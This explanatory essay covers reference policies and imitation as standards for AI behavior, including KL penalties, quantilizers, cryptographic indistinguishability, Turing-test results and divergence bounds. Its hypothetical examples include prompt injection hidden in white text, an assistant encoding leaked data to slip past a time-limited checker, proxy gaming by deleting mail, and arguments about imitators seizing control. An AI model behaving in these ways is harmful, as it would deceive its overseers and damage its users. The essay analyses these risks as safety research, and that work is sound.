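# Human imitation and reference policies as standards for acceptable AI behavior

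## What it means to judge an AI by a reference

One way to set a standard for an AI system is to pick an example of acceptable behavior and require the system to stay close to it. The appeal is that nobody has to write down what good behavior is. The example, or reference, can be one person, a group of people, or a model that has learned to predict human text. AI safety researchers have discussed such standards since the mid-2010s, and companies that train language models routinely use a version of them, mostly for engineering reasons.

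Nobody knows how to write down in full what counts as acceptable behavior. Suppose someone wants an AI assistant to handle their email and starts a list of rules: answer promptly, be polite, keep the salary figures private. Every rule has exceptions, and the most damaging omissions are the ones the author never thought of. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives the example of a trading agent that sets off a market crash while making money, because its goal covered only the money. A record of how a sensible person trades or answers mail contains many unwritten rules because the person was following them, but it also contains the person's bad habits.

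### The email assistant, and some terms

Suppose a supplier sends a message asking to move Thursday's meeting. The AI assistant can accept the new time, leave the message in the inbox for the user, or delete it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For this message, it might give 80% to accepting, 19% to leaving it, and 1% to deleting it. People have policies too, but we can only estimate their probabilities from records of what they did.

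The *reference policy* is the policy to which the assistant's behavior must stay close. If that is the user's own policy, the user is the *demonstrator*, meaning the person or people whose recorded actions the AI copies. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, describes putting a group of demonstrators in a house with a computer, showing them images, video and audio, and recording what they type in response. What they type counts as the actions, and everything that reaches them between actions counts as an observation. A learning algorithm fits a policy to the record, and the operators freeze that policy once they are satisfied with it. The result is an *imitator*, a model that learns to predict the demonstrator's actions and then runs in the demonstrator's place. The simplest way to build one is *behavior cloning*, which is ordinary supervised prediction with the situation as the input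 and the recorded action as the correct output.

The *horizon* is the number of steps in a task. Replying to one supplier has a horizon of 1. Handling a day's inbox of fifty messages has a horizon of 50, and each action affects what comes next, since a supplier who gets no answer will write again or give up. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers shape language models, the usual setup treats a complete response as a single action and draws the next prompt from a fixed dataset, so the horizon is often 1. That setup suits a chatbot answering one question better than an assistant managing someone's email.

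A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that stands in for what people want. For the email assistant, it could be how soon each message leaves the inbox. This score works fairly well while the assistant behaves roughly like its user, who clears messages by dealing with them, but the fastest way to clear a message is to delete it. *Overoptimization* happens when training pushes the proxy so far that results on the true goal get worse.

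### Three measures of distance

Write $\rho$ for the reference policy and $\pi$ for the AI's. Suppose the user and the assistant treat the supplier's message like this:

| Action | User ($\rho$) | Assistant ($\pi$) | Ratio $\pi/\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new time | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Leave it in the inbox | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Delete it | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 |

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any one event. With a finite list of actions $a$ it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

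$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\rho)=\max_{E}\,|\pi(E)-\rho(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a)-\rho(a)|=\tfrac12(0.05+0.09+0.04)=0.09$$

The widest gap here is in the probability that the message leaves the inbox, by acceptance or deletion. That probability is 0.90 under the assistant and 0.81 under the user.

The *likelihood ratio* of an action, $\pi(a)/\rho(a)$, is how many times as likely the AI is to take that action as the reference is. The last column of the table lists these ratios, and the largest is usually the most concerning. A *likelihood-ratio cap* sets a maximum ratio for every action. This assistant's largest ratio is 5, so it meets a cap of 5 but not a cap of 4.

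*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of that ratio, with the average taken over the AI's own behavior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}\approx 0.052-0.064+0.080=0.068\ \text{nats}$$

A *nat* is the unit used with natural logarithms, and 1 nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The result depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the user's behavior instead, with $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, gives 0.057. KL divergence is therefore not strictly a distance, although Lambert observes that everyone in the field calls it one.

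So the same assistant differs from its user by 9 percentage points in total variation, 0.068 nats in KL divergence, or a factor of 5 in the largest ratio. The first two figures sound mild, but the third might better reflect the concerns of someone who has just lost a supplier over a deleted message. If the user *never* deletes such messages, even one deletion in a million by the assistant makes both the largest ratio and the KL divergence infinite, while total variation hardly changes.

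KL divergence and probability ratios also accumulate differently over a long task. If fifty messages like this one arrive in a day and the assistant treats each independently, the KL divergences add up to about 3.4 nats, which is why people speak of a *KL budget* for a whole task. The ratios multiply, so three deletions in a row are 125 times as likely from the assistant as from the user.

### How a language model is made, and where the reference enters

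Most of the references now in use are models, so it helps to know how a language model is trained. Developers first train a network to predict text, mostly from the web, which produces a *base model*. Many now add a stage that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls mid-training, in which the model continues to train on prediction with perhaps 100 to 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of selected text heavy in mathematics and code. The model then learns to reproduce good responses from demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step as a form of behavior cloning. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is typically where the reference is used. *A First-Principles Derivation of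 LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that developers freeze a copy of the model as it stood after the demonstrations (or sometimes the base model), and the training objective penalizes the model for drifting away from the copy.

The stages produce very different policies. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then continues, as a web page might, with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar for 2009. A model that has gone through the later stages gives the name, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to the objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.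 Since a base model imitates human text in general rather than a person doing this job, it might well answer the supplier's email by writing three more emails from the supplier.

The recipe has changed considerably since 2022. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, and their demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. They then had contractors rank model outputs, trained a *reward model* to predict the rankings, and used its score as the proxy reward. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million demonstrations, most of them generated by other AI models. The stages now also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations, then reinforcement learning, then both again, with each stage used to collect material for the next.

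Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most training on human preferences still includes a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, partly because their rewards, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, are harder to exploit, and partly because they want the model to explore further.

### Where the idea came from

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers about the simplest possible reference standard, a "copycat" AI that works out what its user would do and does it. To define what it means for a person to be in the AI's situation, he imagines the user operating the AI by remote control, for her own purposes, with outputs in exactly the AI's format. If she is bad at the job, she can have another AI as a helper, and the copycat imitates the pair. The copycat can still use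 ordinary planning algorithms to predict which plan she would choose.

The stated advantage is that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do." It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. This approach requires no theory of human values, and Christiano thought it ruled out most catastrophic outcomes in a way that is unusually simple and easy to understand.

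The guarantee is weaker when the user knows things that the assistant can't see. Christiano proposed letting the predictor predict as well as it can from the inputs it has. Suppose the user deletes one supplier message in a hundred, always because she has just settled the matter by phone. An assistant that sees only the mail can delete supplier messages at the same rate and still delete ones she would have kept. Christiano himself raised a stronger objection. A real machine can't match a person exactly, and in his example of a robot stacking blocks, the closest available match is a robot that always fails. He concluded that nobody has the guarantee.

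In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that imitation was already common, since image recognition systems copy the people who label images and translation systems copy translators. Reinforcement learning was the main exception. He expected that as systems grew, imitation would be more likely to stop working well enough than to become dangerous, so developers would replace it or add to it. That is roughly what happened, and reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in building a leading model.

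Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, wanted a system more useful than a copy of the reference and less alarming than one that maximizes a score. Her *quantilizer* ranks the reference's actions by a proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q. MIRI described it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, with expected harm at most 1/q times that of the reference. MIRI also warned that a great deal depends on the choice of reference.

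The KL penalty has a separate origin, in control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. Its tunes wandered, so they trained it further by reinforcement learning, with rules from music theory as the reward. But following the rules doesn't make a melody good, and they did not trust hand-written rewards in general, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalized divergence from it. They traced this method to work by Todorov in 2007. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than the old ones.

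Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same kind of penalty to training on human judgments of text. In one of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and people compared the continuations only for style, such as how positive they sounded. Nobody scored whether the text made sense or stayed on topic, so the researchers relied on the penalty for that. With just 5,000 comparisons, they trained a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The reference supplied the part of the specification that nobody had written, much as the user's old mail would for an email assistant.

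### Target, menu and anchor

These proposals all involve keeping an AI near a reference, but they use the reference for different purposes. In the earlier example, the user deletes 1% of such messages, and the proxy rewards getting messages out of the inbox quickly.

When the reference is a *target*, the assistant tries to reproduce the user's policy directly, without using a proxy. It deletes 1% of the messages and leaves 19% of them in place because the user does. The copycat and the demonstration stage of language-model training both work this way. This approach also reproduces the demonstrator's flaws.

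When the reference serves as a *menu*, the user's policy supplies the candidate actions and the assistant uses the proxy to choose among them. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the tenth of the user's behavior that scores highest on the proxy. Deletion ranks first because it clears a message fastest, and acceptance ranks second. The top tenth therefore consists of her deletions (1 percentage point) and some of her acceptances (9 points), so the assistant deletes 10% of the messages and accepts the other 90%. Deleting at ten times her rate is bad, but an assistant that maximized the same proxy would delete every message. The quantilizer also never takes an action that the user never takes, however well it would score.

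When the reference is an *anchor*, training raises the proxy and penalizes distance from the reference. A large penalty keeps the assistant near the user's 1%, and a small one lets it move toward the policy that maximizes the proxy. The penalty puts no fixed limit on any particular action, so a large enough proxy reward for deletion can outweigh it.

The reference also has to meet different requirements in each job. A target has to be good itself. A menu can be mediocre overall, provided that good actions appear on it reasonably often and terrible ones very rarely. An anchor mainly has to sit in a region where the proxy is still informative. Ziegler and colleagues gave staying in such a region as one purpose of their penalty, since a reward model trained on one kind of text may be worthless on another. A rambling base model would be a bad target for the email assistant, but it might still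 work as a menu if it writes a decent reply one time in twenty and the proxy can be used to pick that reply out.

A single training run often combines two of these uses. In the InstructGPT recipe, the contractors' demonstrations are the target, and the model trained to copy them then becomes the anchor for reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the final model near this frozen anchor, but it doesn't measure the model's distance from the contractors themselves.

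## Stating the standard as indistinguishability from humans

"Do what the user would do" can't yet be enforced as a standard because it doesn't specify how closely the AI must match the user or who checks. Cryptographers faced a similar problem decades ago, and their solution, indistinguishability, applies fairly well to AI, with one large gap.

Cryptographers also began with lists of requirements. A protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) had to be private, correct, robust and so on, and the list kept growing. *Simulatable Security for Quantum Protocols* (Unruh, 2004) retells an example by Micali and Rogaway of a protocol that is formally correct and private but still leaks information. Alice and Bob each hold a secret number. They want a computation that reveals Alice's number if Bob's is even, and Bob's number if it is odd. In the flawed protocol, they compute this properly,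 and then Alice sends Bob her number regardless of the result. The result is always correct. Privacy formally holds too, because Bob could always have learned Alice's number by entering an even one. But when Bob's number is odd, he still learns Alice's number, which he shouldn't.

The fix is to describe an ideal version of the whole task instead of listing properties. In Canetti's ideal version, everyone secretly gives their inputs to an outside party they all trust, which does the computation and returns only the results. The real protocol is secure if no efficient observer can tell it from the ideal one. Alice and Bob's protocol fails because an observer can tell the two apart by checking whether Bob learns Alice's number when his own is odd.

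Cryptographers call this *simulation*. Unruh traces it to the 1985 definition of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The definition required that a person who didn't know the proof could fake a transcript of the conversation. If they can, the real conversation can't have taught the listener anything beyond the fact that the statement is true. According to *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), the standard definitions of secure encryption and of joint computation on private data are based on the same notion. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) gave a version that still holds when designers build large protocols out of small ones.

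### The same definition with a human as the ideal

For an AI system, the human takes the place of the trusted party. A *distinguisher* $D$ sets the tasks, reads the whole transcript of what happened, and answers 1 for "AI" or 0 for "human". Write $T_\pi$ for a transcript produced by the AI and $T_\rho$ for one produced by the human reference. The AI meets the standard if

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)=\big|\Pr[D(T_\pi)=1]-\Pr[D(T_\rho)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } D\in\mathcal{D}.$$

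The left-hand side is the distinguisher's *advantage*, which is 0 for a distinguisher that guesses at random and 1 for one that is always right.

Anyone using this definition has to specify four things. For the email assistant, the real system is the entire product, including its prompt, its tools and any filters on its output. The reference is the user, working through the same mail program. The class $\mathcal{D}$ might contain every program that can process a day's transcript in under an hour. The permitted advantage $\varepsilon$ might be 0.01. The developer also has to commit to a system before the distinguisher picks its tasks. Otherwise, the developer could use a different assistant to pass each test.

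The cryptographic version also covers attacks on the system. In Unruh's account, for every attacker on the real protocol there must be an attacker on the ideal one, called the *simulator*, who achieves the same thing, possibly by other means. Suppose a scammer sends an email with instructions hidden in white text, which might fool an assistant but would never fool a person. The standard allows this vulnerability if some other scam would have done the same damage to the user just as often with a human in the assistant's place. That seems about right for an assistant, though few users would find it reassuring.

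A cryptographer can write down the ideal behavior of a trusted party, usually in a few lines. Nobody can do this for the user, so the human reference is available only as samples. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define security for AI agents as a game against an attacker, but instead of specifying the ideal, they assume a rule that marks each result as helpful and harmless or not. They concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. A human reference is one candidate to replace the assumed rule.

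### What an advantage of 0.01 rules out

The definition has a useful consequence. Take any event $E$ that a distinguisher in the class can check, such as "the assistant emailed the salary figures to a supplier". One possible distinguisher answers 1 exactly when $E$ happens. Its advantage is the difference between the two probabilities of $E$, so

$$\Pr_\pi(E)\le\Pr_\rho(E)+\varepsilon.$$

This holds for every checkable event, including events that nobody thought of in advance. If the class contains every possible test, the largest advantage is exactly the total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts. Otherwise, the guarantee doesn't cover events that no test in the class can check. For example, a program limited to an hour can't check whether the assistant has hidden the salary figures in its word choices using a code that takes a year to break.

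For rare disasters the bound is very weak. Suppose a human causes some disaster in one day's work in a billion, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Then the AI's probability can be as high as

$$0.000000001+0.01\approx 0.01,$$

or ten million times the human rate. A company with a million such assistants could see 10,000 disasters a day without violating the standard. A million human users would see one roughly every three years.

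Cryptographers avoid this problem by demanding a negligible advantage, which they can usually get by making the key longer. AI developers have no comparable parameter to adjust. Guaranteeing that the AI causes this disaster at no more than twice the human rate would require an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion.

Testing can't establish such a low probability either. If an event has probability $p$ in each trial, then $n$ independent trials all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*: after $n$ trials without the event, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 300 trials without the event, and ruling out one in a billion takes 3 billion, which at a million inboxes a day is more than eight years. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the AI has to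 behave the same way in both.

The advantage of an ordinary distinguisher, one that answers 1 about half the time, is easier to measure. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 19,000 transcripts from each side. But this covers only one distinguisher, and the definition requires the bound to hold for all of them.

### Would a good imitator take over?

In the most ambitious use of this standard, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they had it. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore imitate humans terribly on both counts, and the failure would be very easy to spot. A highly advanced imitator should imitate humans well,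 so it wouldn't do this.

"Total control over humanity" is an event that any distinguisher could check, and its rate in the human record is zero, so the bound puts the AI's probability of it at $\varepsilon$ or less. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 still allows up to a 1% chance of takeover, which is too high to be reassuring. The argument therefore also requires that the imitator's remaining errors not make takeover more likely. Cohen and Hutter think the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects that they would, and they rebut six arguments for expecting it, mostly about a goal-directed process arising inside the imitator. They limit their claim to imitation learners and say that other types of AI are worth worrying about.

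No human has taken over the world because no human has been able to. The relevant trials for estimating the rate of takeover are the people who could have taken total control and had to decide whether to. There have been none, so the rule of three gives no bound. Applying it to all of the roughly hundred billion people who have lived would wrongly put the rate below 3 in a hundred billion. The long record of people who took as much power as they could get is discouraging evidence about what someone with that choice would do.

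Defenders can answer that people gain power gradually, that most eventually stop wanting more, and that many imitators would hold one another in check. These points are reasonable, but the last one depends on the imitators' limited power rather than their human motives, so it would apply just as well to any other kind of weak AI.

The objection removes "no human has ever done this" as evidence about motives. It does less damage to the claim that very few people would accept extinction, since almost everyone has family and friends they want to keep alive. But that claim still extrapolates to a situation nobody has been in, and it doesn't rule out a tyrant who wants living subjects. The core argument looks fairly strong for an imitator with roughly human abilities doing human jobs, where the record applies, but it gets weaker as the imitator's powers grow.

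### What Turing tests have measured

The Turing test is the best-known attempt to run a distinguisher. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had 284 people play 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. The median game had eight messages.

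Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time when it was prompted to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Llama 3.1 405B won 56% of its games with the same prompt. When the models were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human and given some background facts, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama won 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the interrogators weren't just guessing. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with a new group of people. GPT-5 won 59% of those, and Llama again won 56%.

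GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test but was far from indistinguishable from a person under the cryptographic definition. That definition uses the absolute value of the advantage, so a judge who is reliably wrong counts as much as one who is reliably right. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time, an advantage of 0.46 in this two-way game. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that one could call this result a failure. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations.

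Software can do much better than human interrogators on the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software judges on 557 of the longer pairs of dialogues. The human interrogators had been right on 54.6% of these pairs, an advantage of 0.09. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the statistics of word choice, was right on 89.4%, an advantage of 0.79. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 77.9%. These software judges are newer than the chatbots they judged and may have trained on similar output, so the comparison favors them somewhat.

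The judges also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0% when the AI had the slangy persona, while GPTZero's held steady. Against ELIZA, GPTZero's accuracy was only 59%, while Claude recognized ELIZA every time. This is a good reason for the definition to quantify over a class of distinguishers rather than rely on a single one.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons a judge may fail to tell AI outputs from human ones: the outputs may overlap so much that no judge could succeed, or the judge may miss a real difference. They collected answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding from people and from GPT models, and asked more than 3,800 people to tell them apart. People got worse at this as the models improved. When asked to pick the human answer, their sensitivity (0 means guessing)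 dropped from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. But the answers still differed in ways people missed. A simple statistical model using a dozen features, such as length, typos and punctuation, identified GPT-5's answers 92.5% of the time, down from 98.3% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 as a judge had a sensitivity of about 2.

A short chat is a weak test of safety, even with a perfect judge. Eight messages about someone's weekend don't reveal what the AI would do with a company's bank account, or how it would act in a situation that comes up once in ten thousand days. Jones and Bergen found that 61% of games included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. They suggest tests lasting hours, expert judges, and practice with feedback, any of which might change the result.

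The test is also too strict, because an AI can fail it over differences from humans that don't matter. Typos and ignorance both reveal that a writer is human, and ignorance was among the interrogators' best clues. An email assistant that spells correctly and knows the time zones would fail against GPTZero or a good feature model, though nobody would want those traits changed.

### A working version from copyright law

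In one field, researchers have built systems to a definition of this type. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted a guarantee that a model wouldn't reproduce copyrighted works from its training data. To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. So their reference is a "safe" model that never had access to the work $C$. They call a model $p$ *$k$-near access-free* if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

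$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^k\cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

This caps the likelihood ratio at $2^k$. Summing over the outputs in an event shows that the same cap applies to every event, including "the output is substantially similar to $C$". Unlike the advantage bound, this cap ensures that events that are rare under the safe model stay rare. With $k=10$, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the safe model has at most about a one-in-a-million chance.

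Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. Their method splits the training data in two so that each copyrighted work falls in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The new model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output, then rescales them to add up to 1. If only one model has memorized a poem, the other gives it a very low probability. If the total variation distance between the two models on some prompt is 0.5, the new model gives any output at most twice the probability that either of them does, so $k$ is 1.

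Aloni Cohen of the University of Chicago (not the Cohen who is Hutter's coauthor) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that this isn't enough. One problem arises when a prompt describes a book's ideas without quoting it. Suppose the model that trained on the book always answers such a prompt with the full text, and the other model would produce that text once in a trillion tries. The book is then the only output that both models could produce, so rescaling raises its probability from one in a trillion to certainty. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but the cap for that prompt is now a trillion, which is too high to protect anyone.

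The other problem is that the guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, and a user can send many. Suppose a safe model flips a fair coin, while the real model's coin lands on the correct bit of a secret text 50.35% of the time. The real model satisfies the definition with a seemingly strict $k=0.01$, but a user who repeats the same question a few hundred thousand times will almost certainly learn the bit, and can then move on to the next one. Cohen proved that a user can recover an entire training set this way, however small $k$ is.

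Cohen's replacement compares what a user produces after any number of prompts with what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the copyrighted work. It requires that a user who would be very unlikely to copy in that "clean room" also be unlikely to copy in reality. Cohen shows that a known privacy technique achieves this if no copyrighted work influences more than one item in the training data. He regards the result as mostly theoretical, because the bound gets worse in proportion to the number of works.

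The same problem arises for an email assistant. Likelihood ratios multiply, so capping the ratio at 2 for each message still allows a ratio of $2^{50}$ over a day of fifty messages. The definition above therefore compares whole transcripts and lets the distinguisher choose each message after seeing the last reply.

### What the definition leaves open

The indistinguishability standard doesn't settle who the human "in the AI's situation" is. Christiano's answer was the user operating the system by remote control, which works for email but less well for an AI that reads ten thousand messages at once or has abilities no person has. One can compare such an AI with real people in their own jobs or with an imaginary person who has the AI's powers, but records exist only for the real people. The dispute over Cohen and Hutter's argument is largely about which comparison to use.

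Speed is another problem, because an assistant that replies within a second can be identified as an AI from its response time alone. Jones and Bergen handled this by delaying the AI's messages according to their length. A developer who wants a fast assistant would more likely hide the timestamps from the distinguisher. But then the standard limits what the assistant does in each transcript and not how many transcripts it completes, so an AI that does a year of ordinary human work in a morning can pass, whether or not that much work so quickly is acceptable.

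The number of copies matters for a similar reason. Suppose each of a million users has a 1% chance of deleting all her mail on any given day, and each of a million assistants has the same chance. If the users act independently, they lose about 10,000 inboxes every day. But if the assistants all react to the same trigger, such as a phrase in a newsletter, they delete no inboxes on most days and all million on one day in a hundred. Only a distinguisher that reads many transcripts together can detect this difference.

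Finally, the standard depends on how capable the judges are and what they may look at. GPT-4.5 came close to passing or did better than a person when members of the public judged it for five minutes, but it failed when detection programs read the full text, as nearly any useful assistant would. For the email assistant, a sensible compromise might be a very capable judge that sees which messages the assistant accepted, ignored, forwarded or deleted, but not the text it wrote. The judge then couldn't identify the assistant by its punctuation, but it would also miss a rude reply.

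## Choosing a measure of closeness

Limiting a distinguisher's advantage to 0.01 gives almost no protection against rare disasters, while capping the likelihood ratio protects fairly well. These measures are easier to compare with the others if we ask how much probability each allows the AI to give a terrible action that the reference takes with probability $p$.

Suppose the terrible event $E$ is that the company's salary file goes to a supplier during a day's work. The user lets this happen with probability $p$ and the assistant with probability $r$. Under each measure, we limit the distance between the assistant's behavior and the user's. The largest $r$ possible within that limit shows how much protection the measure gives.

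### How likely may a disaster become?

As shown earlier, a total variation distance of at most $\delta$ gives $r\le p+\delta$, and a likelihood ratio of at most $M$ for every outcome gives $r\le Mp$.

KL divergence from the AI to the reference, the direction that training penalties use, takes a little more work. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) splits it exactly into four terms:

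$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=r\ln\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}+r\,D_E+(1-r)\,D_{\text{not }E}$$

Here $D_E$ is the divergence between the two policies on days when the file leaks, and $D_{\text{not }E}$ is the divergence on all other days. Neither can be negative, so under a KL budget of $K$ the first two terms can total at most $K$. If an assistant copies the user exactly except in how often the file leaks, both divergences are zero and the assistant can use the whole budget to change how often the file leaks.

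With $p$ at one in a million and a KL budget of 10 nats, the largest $r$ is about 76%. The assistant then leaks the file about 760,000 times as often as the user does. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 13.5, so the 76% of days with a leak contribute about 10.3 nats to the divergence, and the other days contribute about −0.3. A cap of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, on the likelihood ratio allows an $r$ of only about 2.2%, because it limits the log ratio to 10 for every outcome, while the KL budget limits only the average.

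*Chi-squared divergence* falls between them. It is the average likelihood ratio over the AI's own behavior, minus 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\rho(a))^2}{\rho(a)}=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}-1$$

Because it averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm, a huge ratio costs far more. Lumping all outcomes into "leak" and "no leak" can only reduce this divergence (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

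$$\frac{(r-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\le\chi^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r\le p+\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\chi^2}.$$

A cap of $e^{10}$ on every ratio keeps the average ratio below $e^{10}$ too, which limits chi-squared to $e^{10}-1$. That in turn limits the KL divergence to 10 nats, since the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, likewise note that a cap bounds KL and related divergences. The reverse doesn't hold, so the first three limits in this table run from strictest to loosest:

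| Limit | Most the AI may do it if $p$ is one in a million | If $p$ is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most $e^{10}$ | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| Chi-squared at most $e^{10}-1$ | 15% | 0.47% |
| KL, AI to reference, at most 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| KL, reference to AI, at most 10 nats | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The total variation limit does well in the first column only because 0.01 is a much tighter limit than the others. In the second column, the event is a thousand times rarer under the reference, which cuts the cap's bound by a factor of 1,000 and the chi-squared bound by about 32 but barely changes the KL bound. With a limit of 10 nats, the KL bound would fall to 1% only if the user leaked the file with probability around $10^{-437}$. A developer could also reach 1% by keeping $p$ at one in a million and lowering the limit to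 0.08 nats.

Researchers working on privacy have had to make the same choice, since they want to limit how much one person's record can change a published result. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, studied a family of divergences with an adjustable order $\alpha$. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. For orders above 1, a limit of $\varepsilon$ gives

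$$r\le(e^{\varepsilon}p)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

In Mironov's example, with order 10 and a limit of 0.1, an event's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.586, a factor of 1.17, while a one-in-a-million event can become 4.36 times as likely. Mironov points out that anyone using such a limit must estimate the baseline risk before deciding whether the increase is tolerable. A cap, by contrast, permits the same factor for every event.

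KL can do nearly as well as a cap if the log-ratio hardly varies. Vyas and colleagues proved that if the log-ratio stays within a fraction $\epsilon$ of its average except with probability $\delta$, then the event bound is the cap's bound with the budget multiplied by $1+\epsilon$, plus $\delta$. But for rare events, the added $\delta$ causes the same problem as in total variation. The leaking assistant is also far from meeting this condition, since its log-ratio is 13.5 on most days and −1.4 on the rest.

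These figures are the most that each limit permits, and an AI may not reach them. Training would push it toward them if the proxy reward favored the disaster. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) concluded that KL was too weak to prevent overoptimization in training on a fixed set of human preferences. They proposed a one-line change to a standard training method that brings in chi-squared instead, and proved that the modified method is more robust.

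### What the reference never does

A finite limit on KL from the AI to the reference does guarantee that the AI never takes an action the reference never takes. If the user never empties the whole mailbox and the assistant sometimes does, the sum contains the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero, which is infinite. A finite limit on chi-squared or on the likelihood ratio also rules the action out.

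KL from the reference to the AI averages over what the *user* does. She never empties the mailbox, so that action contributes nothing to the sum. The assistant pays only indirectly, because probability spent on emptying the mailbox has to come from the things she does do. *RAMAC* (2025) derives the resulting bound for actions outside the reference's behavior:

$$r\le 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)}$$

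A divergence of 0.01 nats allows the imitator to take actions the user would never take about 1% of the time, and 10 nats allows them 99.995% of the time. Behavior cloning minimizes the divergence in this direction. It rewards the imitator for giving high probability to the actions in the record, so it penalizes leaving out something the user does far more than adding something she would never do.

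The absolute guarantee also usually doesn't apply when the reference is a language model, because a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. Behavior that such a reference seems never to produce is usually just very rare, so the bounds in the table apply instead.

### Total variation and a perfect reference

Total variation fails in a different way, and using a better reference policy doesn't fix the problem. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that maximizes a proxy while keeping its total variation distance from a base policy below some limit. The paper proves that the agent makes an action more likely than the base policy does only if that action maximizes the proxy.

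The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit raises the probability of an action that doesn't have the highest proxy score. If a little of that added probability is moved to the highest-scoring action, the first action's contribution to the distance falls by the amount moved, and the second's rises by at most that amount. The new policy still meets the limit and has a higher proxy score, so the original policy wasn't the best available.

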